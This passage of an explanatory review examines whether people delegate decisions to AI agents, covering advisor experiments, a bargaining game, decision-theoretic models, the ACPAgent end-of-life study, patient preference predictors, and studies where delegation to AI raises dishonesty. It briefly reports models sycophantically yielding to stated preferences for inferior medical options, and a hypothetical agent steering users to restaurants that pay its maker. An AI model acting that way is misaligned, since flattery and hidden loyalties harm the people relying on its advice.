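In the last part of the experiment, participants could refuse. They considered six tasks:

- a disagreement with someone close
- a hostile comment on a public post
- an apology to a friend they had hurt
- $1,000 to divide among charitable causes
- job applications to review
- borderline posts on a forum they moderate

For each task, participants said which advisor, if any, they would consult and which, if any, they would let act for them. They also read messages from five friends asking for advice and chose whether to reply themselves or let an advisor draft the reply.

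Participants refused all three advisors in 12% of the choices about consulting, 27% of those about drafting and 38% of those about acting. Seven people wouldn't consult an advisor on any of the six tasks, and 28 wouldn't let one act on any of them. The gap between consulting and acting is the most reliable finding here, because the same people answered both questions about the same six tasks. The drafting figure is harder to compare with the other two, since the friends' messages described different situations.

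Participants were willing to let an advisor act in 62% of cases, without seeing what it would write or decide. They refused about as often for the three personal tasks (37%), which included sending the apology, as for the three that affected other people (40%). Many people may be comfortable with an agent apologising for them, or they may have agreed more readily because no real friend would read the apology.

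The advisors' values made little difference to which one participants gave permission. When participants let an advisor act, they split almost evenly among the three, so the one that shared both their decision and their reasons (the full match) had no advantage. Park and colleagues emphasise that, after their first choices, participants shifted from the advisor that shared only their reasons towards the full match. They suggest that people may care more about an agent's decisions when it gets more control. The results don't fit this very well, because the full match's lead over the reasons-only advisor was smallest for acting, where control was greatest. It led by 2 percentage points there, compared with 7 for consulting and 9 for drafting, and none of these leads was statistically reliable. Participants couldn't see any replies at this stage, so they may have lost track of which advisor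 was which colour.

The earlier choices aren't fully comparable with the later ones either, because participants had no way to refuse in the first round. Someone who would never ask a chatbot about a friend's birthday still had to choose one of the three options.

Park and colleagues also looked at how strongly each person's scores favoured one value over its rival. The third of participants with the weakest preferences refused in 5% of consulting choices and 16% of drafting choices, compared with 17% and 41% for the third with the strongest. For acting, refusals were common in every group, with no clear trend. The analysis was exploratory and should be repeated before anyone relies on it. If the pattern holds, it is a problem for designers, because the people with the most pronounced values, which would be the easiest for an agent to learn, would be the least interested in its help. A likely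 reason is that someone who already knows what to tell a friend has little use for a draft.

### Choices with money at stake

Nobody in these two studies handed over a decision. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, 243 people played bargaining games for a bonus that averaged $4.50, on top of a $10 payment. In groups of three, they traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. On each turn one player made an offer, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two accepted or declined.

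Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same language model. An advisor suggested a move, which the player could change. A coach commented on a move the player had drafted. A delegate made the move itself, and the player couldn't veto it. On any turn, players could also ignore the AI and play alone.

When asked which they would want in another game, 44% of players chose the advisor, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, and 21% wanted none of them. One player who liked the advisor wrote, "I also like that I still have full control."

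Players' behavior during the games was less lopsided. They used the advisor for 55% of their offers and the delegate for 49%. They sent the advisor's suggestion unchanged only about 71% of the time, so the share of all offers that went out exactly as the AI proposed was higher with the delegate (49%) than with the advisor (roughly 39%). Many people who say they want to keep control will give up much of it when the only alternative is doing all the work. These figures don't show that players actually preferred the delegate, because they never had to choose between the two within a game.

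In every game, players used the AI much more often to make offers than to answer them. With the delegate, the figures were 49% and 26%. Composing a good offer takes effort, while answering one only takes a yes or a no, and players mostly did that themselves.

Groups with access to the delegate gained the most, so Zhu and colleagues argue that people preferred a tool that served them less well. Groups in an earlier experiment without AI captured about 54% of the possible gains, and groups with the delegate captured about 8 percentage points more. This evidence is suggestive, because the difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons (*p* = .10). The advisor and coach groups did about as well as those without AI.

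The researchers also assigned each player's chip values, so the game shows how people treat control when everyone already knows what counts as a good result. Someone delegating an apology to Lena would first have to work out what they care about.

### Reluctance to hand decisions to anyone

People might refuse to delegate a decision because they distrust AI, or because they don't want to delegate it to anyone. Park and colleagues' experiment used only AI advisors, so the 38% who refused to let an AI act could include people who wouldn't let a human assistant write their apology either.

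*Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) reports two paid laboratory experiments, one on hiring and one on forecasting. Participants could delegate decisions to an AI agent and, separately, to a human one. They delegated too little to both, even when the researchers told them that the agents performed better, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human.

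Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf conclude that apparent aversion to algorithms may be mostly a wish to make one's own decisions. If so, making agents more trustworthy will have a limited effect on how much people delegate. This conclusion can be right even though Wheeler and colleagues' respondents trusted human workers more than AI agents (3.41 against 3.02 on a five-point scale), which seems to suggest an aversion to AI itself. People can trust a colleague to do something well and still not want her to decide it for them.

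Neither experiment involved a decision like Maya's. Forecasts, at least, can be checked against a correct answer. If people are reluctant to hand over decisions even when someone else is measurably better at making them, they are probably at least as reluctant when nobody can measure who is better, though this is a guess.

### When delegating makes sense

Whether people are wrong to keep decisions for themselves depends on when delegating is a good idea. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) argue that this depends not only on whether the agent shares your values, but also on its accuracy (how good its beliefs are) and its reach (which options and problems it has access to). People already delegate to financial advisers who charge more than their clients would like, because the advisers know more.

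Herrmann and colleagues first consider universal delegation, in which you would hand over any decision at all. Suppose the agent has exactly your values. You still have to trust its beliefs completely. For any quantity *X* and any threshold *t*, if you learned that the agent expects *X* to be at least *t*, you would have to expect at least *t* as well:

E[*X* | the agent expects *X* ≥ *t*] ≥ *t*

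If the agent's values might differ from yours, the condition is stricter. Whenever you would prefer one action to another after learning everything the agent believes and wants, the agent must prefer it too. A single exception breaks the condition, because some possible decision will be a choice between exactly those two actions. If Maya's agent agrees with her about everything except that it would hide a forgotten dinner to spare Lena's feelings, she shouldn't give it authority over everything.

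Delegating a decision is much easier to justify when the agent knows better than the person which option will meet the person's goal. Suppose Maya wants to take Lena to a restaurant to make up for the missed dinner. A place Lena loves is worth 10 to Maya, and any other place is worth 0. If Maya guesses, she picks well half the time, so her expected value is 5. Her agent has read years of messages about food and knows what Lena likes, but it also favours restaurants that pay its maker a commission, so it picks badly two times in ten. Maya's expected value is 8 if the agent chooses, so she should let it, even though it doesn't fully share her values.

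Now suppose Maya is deciding how to word the apology. She knows Lena well and would get it right nine times in ten, while the agent would get it right eight times in ten. The agent and its misalignment are the same as before, but she should write this message herself.

Herrmann and colleagues generalise this comparison with a score for a decision-maker who has to accept or reject gambles. *L* is the average cost of the wrong calls, which include rejecting a gamble that would have paid off, and *G* is the average gain from accepting gambles that do pay off. The score is *S* = *L* − *G*, so lower is better, and you should delegate when

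*S*<sub>agent</sub> ≤ *S*<sub>self</sub>

The agent's score depends on its reach, because it covers the gambles that the agent would meet, which may differ from yours. In one of the paper's examples, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values. Alice can face any of three boxes, each of which might cost her money. Bob can face the same three and two more that contain only gains. Alice's score is −0.11 and Bob's is lower, at −1.57, so she should let Bob decide, and she could pay him a small fee and still be better off. A personal agent can have a similar advantage if it watches for cancelled tables all night while Maya sleeps. But reach can also make things worse, since an agent with access to her bank account can get into kinds of trouble that a restaurant guide can't.

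Throughout their argument, Herrmann and colleagues assume that people and AI systems each choose whatever has the highest expected value by their own standards. They admit that this is often untrue of both, and offer the assumption as a benchmark.

### How the participants compare with the benchmark

Much of what people did looks reasonable by this standard. They varied how much they would hand over by the kind of task, as one should with an imperfect agent. Refusing the full-match advisor can also make sense, because sharing someone's values doesn't help much without information about the people involved. Its makers had built it from 21 questionnaire answers, and it had no details about the participant's friends or the job applicants.

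The benchmark also helps explain why people demand more of an agent that acts for them than of one that only advises them. Bad advice does little harm if the user can ignore it, and an unexpected recommendation may raise a point the user had missed. But when the agent acts on its own, the user bears the full consequences of its mistakes.

Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf's finding is harder to fit into Herrmann and colleagues' framework. Their participants kept too many decisions, even though they knew that the agents did better and had money at stake. Herrmann and colleagues count only how a decision turns out, so it makes no difference who made it. One could add a term, *c*, for the value a person places on making the decision themselves, and say that they should delegate only if the agent's expected advantage is greater than *c*. In the restaurant example, the advantage is 8 − 5 = 3. If Maya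 feels that choosing the place herself is part of making up with Lena, *c* might be 4, and she would be right to choose it herself, even though she is more likely to pick badly.

The value of *c* varies by person and task, and it can be negative, as when someone delegates a choice to escape the blame for it. The worry about a less fulfilling life in Wheeler and colleagues' survey resembles one part of *c*, and it had only a small effect. Going from no worry to extreme worry was associated with a drop of about 0.3 points in desired automation. But that question covered only what the user loses. Lena may also mind who wrote Maya's apology. If she does, an agent's message could leave her worse off than a clumsier one from Maya, even if the agent found exactly the words Maya would have used.

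## What happens when people train an agent to make an end-of-life decision for them?

Maya can always take the apology back from her agent and write it herself, but a patient who has lost consciousness can't make her own treatment decisions. Someone else has to decide whether doctors should try to restart her heart. An agent that speaks for her has to do better than the relatives or doctors who would otherwise decide, but not better than she would herself.

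Advance care planning means stating ahead of time which treatments you would want if you became unable to decide. Many people fill in a form once and never look at it again, and hospitals often can't get forms completed elsewhere. Sim and colleagues built a prototype called ACPAgent to explore whether an agent could represent a person's wishes instead. In four workshops in Singapore, 15 people trained it to decide for them about cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), the chest compressions and assisted breathing that doctors use when a heart stops.

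The participants were between 41 and 68 years old, and most had a life-limiting illness in the family or had been ill themselves. Six could not name anyone they trusted to decide for them. Singapore lets people appoint a legal proxy, but doctors don't have to follow the proxy or the care plan when they decide about resuscitation. The law directs them to consider the patient's best interests.

### Five rounds with ACPAgent

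The workshops began with a short video and an information sheet on CPR. According to the sheet, fewer than 17% of hospital patients survive CPR and go home, and it succeeds for fewer than 2% of frail elderly people in long-term care.

Participants then described their values. They picked activities that mattered to them, such as exercise or time with loved ones, and goals of care, such as avoiding suffering or prolonging life. They also rated from 1 to 10 how much pain, and how much expense, they would accept for a longer life. After that they read five scenarios about a cancer patient and imagined being that patient:

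1. You collapse from a treatable infection and recover quickly.
2. The cancer is now incurable. You have one or two years left but feel mostly fine.
3. Chemotherapy has left you bedbound and in some pain, with about a year to live.
4. You live in a nursing home, fairly comfortable but dependent on others and worried about the cost.
5. You drift in and out of consciousness with weeks to live, and your relatives disagree about what to do.

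In each round, participants chose for or against CPR and gave a reason before pressing a button to see what ACPAgent recommended and why. They then said whether they agreed, told it what it had missed, and could change their values before the next scenario.

ACPAgent ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and the participants' input did not change the model. The software inserted their values, the new scenario, and their answers and feedback from the previous round into a prompt. The prompt left out their choice in the current round, so the agent had to predict it. It also left out anything they had said two rounds earlier, although it described the model as having long-term memory.

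Sim and colleagues give an example of a second round with a sample user who loves spending time with grandchildren, wants to avoid pain and being a burden, and refused CPR in the first round. ACPAgent recommends against CPR again, partly because the earlier refusal suggests consistency. It also tells the user that preserving independence is one of their key values, though the user never said so. The claim may come from the prompt, which mentions independence as an example of what people care about.

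One real participant, a 41-year-old woman with no trusted proxy, wanted CPR in the first two scenarios, and ACPAgent recommended it both times. In the third scenario, which described her as bedbound after chemotherapy, she refused CPR, but ACPAgent then recommended it, the same answer she had given in the previous round. The next prompt included her refusal, and in the fourth round ACPAgent also recommended against CPR. After that round she lowered her ratings for pain and cost from 5 to 1, explaining that CPR would be a "burdensome life-prolonging measure". She still remembered the mistake in the group discussion afterwards, and said her confidence in the agent would depend on how often, how deeply and how recently she had tested it.

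### What the 86.7% agreement means

Participants agreed with ACPAgent in 65 of 75 cases, or 86.7%, a rate Sim and colleagues call surprising. They counted a case as agreement if the participant read the recommendation and then said it matched what they would want. In nine of those 65 cases, the participant had chosen the opposite just before seeing the recommendation. ACPAgent therefore matched people's first choices in 56 of 75 cases, or about 75%.

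Sim and colleagues publish every choice, so we can compare ACPAgent with two much simpler methods. One makes the same recommendations for everyone, with CPR in the first two scenarios and no CPR in the other three. The other repeats whatever the person chose in the previous round.

| Scenario | Participants who chose CPR | ACPAgent matched | Fixed rule matched | Repeating the last answer matched |
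| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Treatable infection | 12 of 15 | 12 | 12 | No earlier answer |
| 2. Incurable, feeling fine | 8 of 15 | 12 | 8 | 11 |
| 3. Bedbound | 3 of 15 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| 4. Nursing home | 6 of 15 | 12 | 9 | 12 |
| 5. Weeks to live | 3 of 15 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 32 of 75 | 56 of 75 | 53 of 75 | 43 of 60 |

The fixed rule does nearly as well as the agent. The comparison favors the rule, because it is easy to write one that fits once the answers are known, and another 15 people might answer differently. But the rule isn't arbitrary, because the patient's prospects mostly get worse from one scenario to the next, and participants had just read how rarely CPR helps the very frail. Sim and colleagues acknowledge that their simplified scenarios may have made people more likely to refuse CPR.

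ACPAgent did almost the same thing as repeating the participant's last answer, a strategy that needs no hindsight. From the second round on, its recommendation matched the participant's previous choice in 57 of 60 cases. Participants changed their answer between rounds 17 times, and ACPAgent predicted two of those changes.

A paper form can also repeat an old answer. An agent would be more useful than a form if it could work out what someone's values imply in a situation they never discussed, but ACPAgent mostly failed to do this. A better-designed agent might succeed. ACPAgent was given only one earlier answer at a time, and its instructions to use past decisions may have led it to copy them.

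### How accurate human proxies are

Doctors often ask a patient's relatives for a "substituted judgement". *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this into a factual question about what the patient would have decided in these circumstances and a moral claim that that decision is the right one to make for them.

Relatives often wrongly predict which treatments a patient would want. The main evidence is a review of 16 studies, which *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes. Researchers asked patients whether they would want treatments such as CPR or a ventilator in imagined situations, and separately asked the proxies who would speak for them to predict their answers. Across 2,595 patient-proxy pairs and 19,526 pairs of answers, the proxies were right 68% of the time, as *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making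 is inadequate* reports. A review of studies on dementia, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, gives a similar median of 71%.

These studies have to use imagined situations because nobody can ask an unconscious patient whether the proxy made the right choice. Any study of an AI proxy would have the same problem.

Human accuracy figures also need a baseline. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, proxies predicted whether patients would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke, and they were right 96% of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so always guessing yes would have been right 97.5% of the time. Kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was only 0.18, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

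The evidence is mixed on whether families do better when they have discussed these things beforehand. According to *I Wish I Knew*, earlier conversations make relatives less likely to say that they don't know, but don't clearly make them more accurate. But the dementia review includes a 1994 study in which prior discussion was associated with substantially higher accuracy. Part of the difficulty may be that relatives have wishes of their own. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* concludes that they can't entirely put these aside, even when they believe that their partner's wishes should decide.

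ACPAgent's 75% can't be fairly compared with the 68% for human proxies because, from the second round on, ACPAgent had access to the choice the person had just made in a similar scenario. A daughter who knew that choice could do about as well by repeating it. A fairer test would give relatives and the agent the same information about the same scenarios, including some in which the patient is likely to change their mind.

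### How participants handled the uncertainty

Many participants responded to a hard choice by asking for more facts. A 62-year-old woman wanted ACPAgent to tell her how much she would suffer in each scenario and what her chances were. Without that information, she said, she would assume she would return to normal and accept CPR. A man asked what kind of stroke the scenario involved, because some bedridden people can still get out of bed at times. Another wondered whether his family could afford his care and would want to pay for it.

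Doctors can roughly answer some of these questions, such as how often CPR succeeds in patients like her, but they can't say how much pain she will feel. Sim and colleagues found that some participants expected technology to supply such facts, as if there were a hidden right answer. A language model could easily produce a convincing number, so an agent for these decisions has to be able to indicate when it has no reliable answer.

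Others wanted to attach conditions. "Yes, maybe with some condition. No, with some condition," said the man who worried about cost. A 45-year-old man suggested showing the result as 60% yes and 40% no. A doctor could follow a condition such as "try CPR, but don't keep me on a tube in intensive care until I die", but couldn't act on a 60% yes in the same way. It could mean that the patient is undecided, or that the patient has decided and the agent is unsure what they want. ACPAgent couldn't give either kind of answer, because it was prompted to answer only yes or no on whether the person would want CPR "no matter what".

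Some participants treated the scenarios as a rehearsal. The 41-year-old said she felt the agent was training her, since its questions prompted her to think about what she should tell it. A 60-year-old woman said she didn't know how to speak for herself, but the agent gave her "words that describe what I'm feeling". The agent's accuracy matters less for this purpose, because even a wrong recommendation can help someone work out why they disagree.

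The 41-year-old trusted ACPAgent because she had trained it, but she still wanted another person to witness what she had done. "It's just so cold when it's just me and the bot," she said. Others wanted a human to make the final decision. One man would trust only a doctor, whom he considered the expert. Another thought a decision about life support was too painful to leave to an agent, though he had agreed with ACPAgent's recommendation in four of the five scenarios.

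Several people hoped the agent would spare their relatives guilt. A 45-year-old widow with young children chose CPR in four scenarios even though she knew it rarely works. She wanted her children to know that someone had tried, and said her own survival mattered less. An agent that recorded only her choices might conclude that she wanted to live as long as possible, and request a ventilator and a feeding tube as well. Her reason supports CPR but perhaps no other treatment, and it might not support even CPR if her children grew up and told her they would rather she died peacefully.

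A woman who often interpreted for her mother at medical appointments had the same worry, but as the person who might have to make the decision. She wanted her mother to record her wishes so that she wouldn't feel guilty about making the wrong decision for her. Other researchers have run experiments on the separate question of whether delegating a choice relieves people of responsibility for it.

### Correcting the agent or reflecting with it

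Sim and colleagues distinguish corrective from reflective use of ACPAgent. In corrective use, participants changed their settings or gave the agent instructions to affect its later recommendations. In reflective use, they agreed or disagreed and wrote down their thoughts, without trying to change anything.

All 15 participants made at least one correction, and nine changed their values at least once. They rarely changed the activities they had picked, and more often revised their goals of care and their ratings for pain and cost. Some used every way of steering the agent, while others did little more than respond to its recommendations.

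Participants could correct the agent only in limited ways. They could read its reasoning but not edit it, and they couldn't ask follow-up questions. If someone pointed out after round two that ACPAgent had ignored her family, her comment was included only in the prompt for round three. Changes to the settings lasted longer. The workshops are therefore better evidence of how people react to an agent's account of their values than of how well they could correct the agent over time, for instance by editing a file it keeps about them.

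Using an agent to think through end-of-life choices can be valuable even if the agent never makes a decision. *PreCare* (Hsu, Chou and Chang, 2025) describes a website where three AI assistants help people explore their values, learn about treatments and review their choices before recording them. In a comparison with 12 people, the assistants improved self-exploration, knowledge and confidence, and 92% preferred the version that had them. The study was small, and people who are confident about a choice now may not agree with it in ten years. But if a user has a clear record of her wishes, her doctors may not need an agent to predict them.

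### Four roles for the agent

Participants imagined several uses for an agent like ACPAgent and often moved between them as they talked. Sim and colleagues sorted these uses into four roles based on automation and human control, which Shneiderman treats as separate axes.

| Role | Agent's autonomy | Human control | What participants asked for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elicitor in decision support | Low | High | Details of symptoms and costs, probing questions, a conversational tone, secure data |
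| Educational tool | Low | Low | Scenarios to rehearse, a simpler process, help with family conversations |
| Legal proxy | High | Low | Authority to uphold wishes recorded while lucid, even against relatives |
| Proxy with human sign-off | High | High | A human witness, a neutral recommendation, a doctor or relative who decides |

The educational tool scores low on human control because there is no real decision to control. It should also interact with users differently from the others. A 54-year-old man complained that ACPAgent was "very agreeable" and didn't help him break down the scenarios. He would have liked it to be more critical.

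Support for making the agent a legal proxy came partly from distrust of the people who would otherwise decide. The 62-year-old preferred the agent to relatives who "want you to live no matter what", and to doctors, who she believed were legally required to perform CPR. But another participant pointed out that trust in the agent also depends on who owns and runs it. A hospital that pays for long stays might benefit from an agent that tends to refuse treatment.

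The two roles that give humans a lot of control would not work for some of the people who most need help. If a patient has no relatives, nobody close to them can sign off on the agent's decision. A stranger could, but may not notice that the agent has misunderstood the patient.

### The case for an advocate

Sim and colleagues favour a fifth role, an advocate that would argue for the patient but not decide. They think this could be feasible within five to ten years. An AI proxy would need new laws, whereas an advocate could work alongside existing care plans and legal proxies. It could also help when a patient has few relatives, because a doctor who has never met her would at least hear an account of what she cared about.

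The strongest support for this idea may come from a participant, a 45-year-old man, who knew that his mother wanted a quiet death. In the panic of her last hours he told the doctor something else, and she didn't die the way she had wanted. An advocate could have helped him by repeating what his mother had said, without having to predict what she wanted.

Medical records can also misstate a patient's wishes when no one is panicking. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which patients' stated wishes matched the orders in their records only 30.2% of the time. An agent could check the orders against the patient's own words and alert a doctor when they conflict.

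What an advocate should do is less clear when the patient may have changed her mind. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' preferences about end-of-life care stayed stable, but about 30% changed unpredictably. A 58-year-old participant in Sim and colleagues' study wanted a "buddy" that would grow older with her, but she worried about an agent that never stopped learning, and she liked the stability of legal documents.

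Suppose a patient refused CPR three years ago, and her daughter now tells the agent that the patient changed her mind after her grandson was born. If the agent only repeats old statements, it may argue against what the patient now wants. If it accepts the daughter's word, anyone at the bedside can change what it reports as the patient's wishes. Sim and colleagues suggest specifying in advance which information can change a recommendation and who may supply it, and recording the reasons for major changes. Here, the agent could report both the dated refusal and the daughter's claim, and leave the doctor to weigh them. It would then be keeping records more than advocating for the patient, but that may be safer.

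An advocate also has to disagree with people, which language models don't always do well. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) tests models that play a doctor or vet in simulated conversations. The models were more likely to go along with a medically inferior option when someone stated a preference for it. In matched cases about elderly patients, it made no statistically distinguishable difference overall whether the patient or a caregiver stated the preference. The models also often gave advice without asking what the patient wanted.

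An agent can defensibly give way to a patient about her own treatment, since the decision is hers, but giving way to her son is harder to defend if the agent is there to represent her. These models weren't acting as advocates with a record of the patient's wishes, and having such a record might make them less likely to give way. Designers could test this by having an actor play an upset relative who argues with the agent for ten minutes.

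ACPAgent may also have changed the wishes it was supposed to learn. Participants' first choices differed from its recommendation 19 times, and they accepted the recommendation in nine of those cases. Sim and colleagues suggest that the agent's detailed reasoning helped people reflect on their position. That may be true in some cases, but people might also have agreed out of politeness or because either answer seemed acceptable.

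In the most striking example, a man who had never heard of advance care planning before the workshop refused CPR, then chose it, then refused it again in the last three scenarios. Each time, ACPAgent recommended the opposite, which was his answer from the round before, and each time he said the recommendation matched what he would want. It is hard to say which of his answers an advocate should defend. The researchers could have asked him again a week later without showing him a recommendation. If he still agreed with the agent, its reasoning may have helped him see what he wanted, but if he returned to his first answers, the nine cases would look more like persuasion.

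### Predicting what a patient would want

People have to train ACPAgent while they are well, and many never make any plans. Ethicists have therefore discussed predicting the wishes of patients who left no instructions. Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a "patient preference predictor" in 2014. Researchers would survey many people about their characteristics and the treatments they would want, and a statistical model would use the results to estimate what a particular patient would choose.

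A common objection is that this gives the wrong kind of reason for a decision. Most women of a patient's age might refuse tube feeding, but that isn't her reason for refusing it. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) accept part of this objection in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* and propose a personalised version, the P4. Developers would fine-tune a language model (train it further) on the patient's own emails, social media posts, medical records or answers to earlier questions. This would change the model itself, which ACPAgent does not do.

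Earp and colleagues describe a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state, whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want to continue tube feeding. A model of the general population might predict that she would refuse it, but a P4 could find signs in her own writing that she would want it.

They argue that the P4 could be useful without being very accurate, because human proxies do only slightly better than chance when it isn't clear which treatment is medically best. That is lower than the 68% from the review of 16 studies, but it concerns the cases in which predictions matter most. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* points out that if one treatment were clearly best, doctors could default to it.

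The P4 is open to objections too, because people don't write emails to colleagues to record their wishes about end-of-life care. A model trained on such emails could learn to imitate someone's style without learning what she would choose in intensive care, and its fluency might lead her family to trust it more than they should. Earp and colleagues acknowledge that the early evidence is about writing style and argument rather than treatment choices.

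Some critics also argue that respecting a person's autonomy takes more than giving her what she would have preferred, because she may care about who decides and how. She might want her sister to decide, even knowing that her sister will sometimes get it wrong. Earp and colleagues reply that the P4 could predict this kind of preference too. But if she objects to having a machine infer her wishes, using the P4 to discover that objection would do the very thing she objects to. It would be better to ask her permission while she is well. Earp and colleagues recommend this, though they would let a relative consent if she never answered.

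*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) raises the dilemma stated in its title, and ACPAgent shows how a similar one can arise in practice. The agent added little to a written record when participants repeated their earlier answer, and it usually got the new answer wrong when they changed it. A predictor would have to predict changed answers well to justify its use.

Working predictors have had modest results so far. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports the first proof of concept of a machine-learning predictor, built with data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. It predicted whether someone would want CPR with up to 70.6% accuracy, better than their partners did. As with ACPAgent, it would help to compare this accuracy with that of predicting the more popular answer for everyone.

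In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng reports that GPT-4 predicted patients' choices between two treatments with about 70% accuracy. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers to 64% with ten, then levelled off. ACPAgent used a single earlier answer and the person's stated values. A related poster, *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, used synthetic test data derived from real patients' choices about cancer care.

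None of these experiments shows how well a predictor would work for a patient who has lost the capacity to make decisions. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes another predictor, still in development in Singapore, that would learn from people's responses to structured scenarios and help them make their own decisions.

Accuracy may also vary between groups. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) reports that Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have an order against resuscitation, and attributes this to historical mistrust and cultural differences. Medical records also tend to contain less about what marginalised patients want. A model trained on these records might treat the lack of an order as a wish for resuscitation when nobody had asked the patient. A personalised model avoids some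 of this by using the patient's own words, but it would have the least information about people who have written little.

Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, accept that predictors could help when a patient has left no guidance, but they want more investment in tools that help people state their wishes while they can. This seems the better priority for people who are able and willing to plan. Such tools won't help the 26-year-old whose heart stops one morning, or the parents in their eighties who, according to one workshop participant, refuse to talk about death.

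Families would also have to be willing to consider a predictor's output. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for a patient. Twenty-one supported the idea of a predictor, but a major theme was that the proxy, not the patient's preferences, should determine how the decision is made. The 62-year-old in Singapore wanted an agent because she feared that her relatives would ignore her wishes, and a predictor that her relatives could overrule wouldn't solve that problem.

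## Does delegating a moral choice change what people choose?

Some participants in Singapore hoped an agent would spare their relatives guilt. But guilt also keeps people from doing things they shouldn't, so an agent that takes it away might make them behave worse.

Suppose Tom has promised to help Lena move house on Saturday, and then someone offers him concert tickets for the same day. He would feel awful typing "I can't come." If he tells his agent "Sort out Saturday, I'd love to make the concert," he may find it easier to let Lena down, especially if the agent thinks up the excuse. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) call this awful feeling a moral cost in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. People often turn down a dishonest profit because they don't want to look dishonest to themselves or others, and they cheat more when something lowers that moral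 cost.

An agent could also have the opposite effect. If Tom had told it a month earlier to keep his promises to friends, it would turn down the tickets without being tempted. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* supports this view with a game in which group members pay into a shared fund and risk losing the money they kept if the fund misses its target. People who played through artificial delegates were more willing to contribute. The Brussels university VUB describes a different study in which people with artificial delegates also seemed more willing to contribute, but their groups were no more successful because the delegates struggled with unexpected events and last-minute decisions.

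### Dividing $10 through ChatGPT

Tontrup and Sprigman, in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, used a simpler game, the dictator game. One participant, the allocator, divides $10 between themselves and a recipient, who has no say. Allocators could involve ChatGPT, which carried out the transfer by giving the recipient a code needed for payment. About 35% of allocators did so, and not to save time, since involving ChatGPT made the experiment much longer.

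Allocators who involved ChatGPT transferred less money. The difference was statistically significant, meaning it is unlikely to be due to chance, but significance doesn't measure how much less recipients received.

In a control condition, an ordinary computer program replaced ChatGPT and followed the same procedure. The program also put some distance between the allocator and the recipient, but people are less likely to think of it as an agent that can share the blame. The control therefore helps separate the effect of distance from the effect of sharing blame. Tontrup and Sprigman conclude that many people see AI as able to take on moral responsibility, and that they act more selfishly when it does.

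Allocators chose whether to involve ChatGPT, and prosocial people, who would normally give more, were significantly more likely to do so. This counts against the possibility that stingier people were the ones who involved it. Tontrup and Sprigman's explanation is that generous people feel worse about keeping the money, so they gain more from sharing the responsibility.

Suppose, for illustration, that keeping all $10 would make a generous allocator feel guilt as bad as losing $6. That would leave her with the equivalent of $4, so she prefers to split the money evenly and keep $5. If ChatGPT halves her guilt and the wait is as bad as losing $1, keeping everything is worth $10 − $3 − $1 = $6 to her, so she involves ChatGPT and gives nothing. A selfish allocator whose guilt is only as bad as losing $1 would keep everything in either case. Involving ChatGPT would reduce his guilt by the equivalent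 of 50 cents, but the wait would be as bad as losing $1, so he doesn't bother.

The objection still partly holds, because some generous people may have already decided to keep more than usual and then looked for a comfortable way to do it. Researchers could rule this out by randomly assigning people to use ChatGPT. Allocators who held the AI more responsible for the transfer were also more likely to involve it, but this belief could have either led them to involve it or helped them justify doing so.

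### Four ways to report a die roll

Köbis and colleagues studied cheating with a task used in hundreds of earlier experiments. Participants see a die roll, report the number, and earn one cent for each point they report. Someone who rolls a 1 can earn five extra cents by reporting a 6.

In the first experiment, 597 Americans each had ten rolls to report. Some reported the numbers themselves, and the others had to use one of three ways to instruct a simple program to report for them.

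| Who or what reports | How a participant cheats | Honest participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The participant | Enters a number higher than the roll | About 95% |
| A program that follows rules | Specifies a false number to report for a given roll | About 75% |
| A program that learns from examples | Picks example data in which reports exceed the rolls | About 50% |
| A program with a goal | Turns a dial from "maximize accuracy" towards "maximize profit" | About 15% |

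In a second experiment, with 801 people, delegation was optional. About half of those who could delegate did so, regardless of which kind of program they had, and their honesty rates were very similar to those in the table.

Köbis and colleagues had predicted more cheating with examples and goals, because these let people cause a lie without stating it. They hadn't expected honesty to drop from 95% to 75% with rules. Plausible deniability can't explain that drop, because participants who write rules have to spell out the lie. Perhaps writing a single rule feels less like lying than repeatedly entering false numbers.

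### What happens to a roll of 1

Everyone saw the same ten rolls: 6, 6, 3, 1, 4, 5, 3, 3, 1 and 3. They add up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents.

The fourth roll is a 1. Someone reporting their own rolls has to enter a 6 to get six cents for it. Someone delegating through rules has to tell the program to report 6 whenever the die shows 1. Both have to lie explicitly about a particular number.

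With the dial, the participant only chooses a setting. The program converts it into a target total between 35 and 60, then picks numbers at random and adjusts them until they add up to the target. If the target is 45, the program might report 6, 6, 5, 4, 4, 6, 4, 3, 3 and 4. The fourth roll, which was a 1, is now reported as a 4, and the participant earns ten extra cents without having mentioned that roll or any false number.

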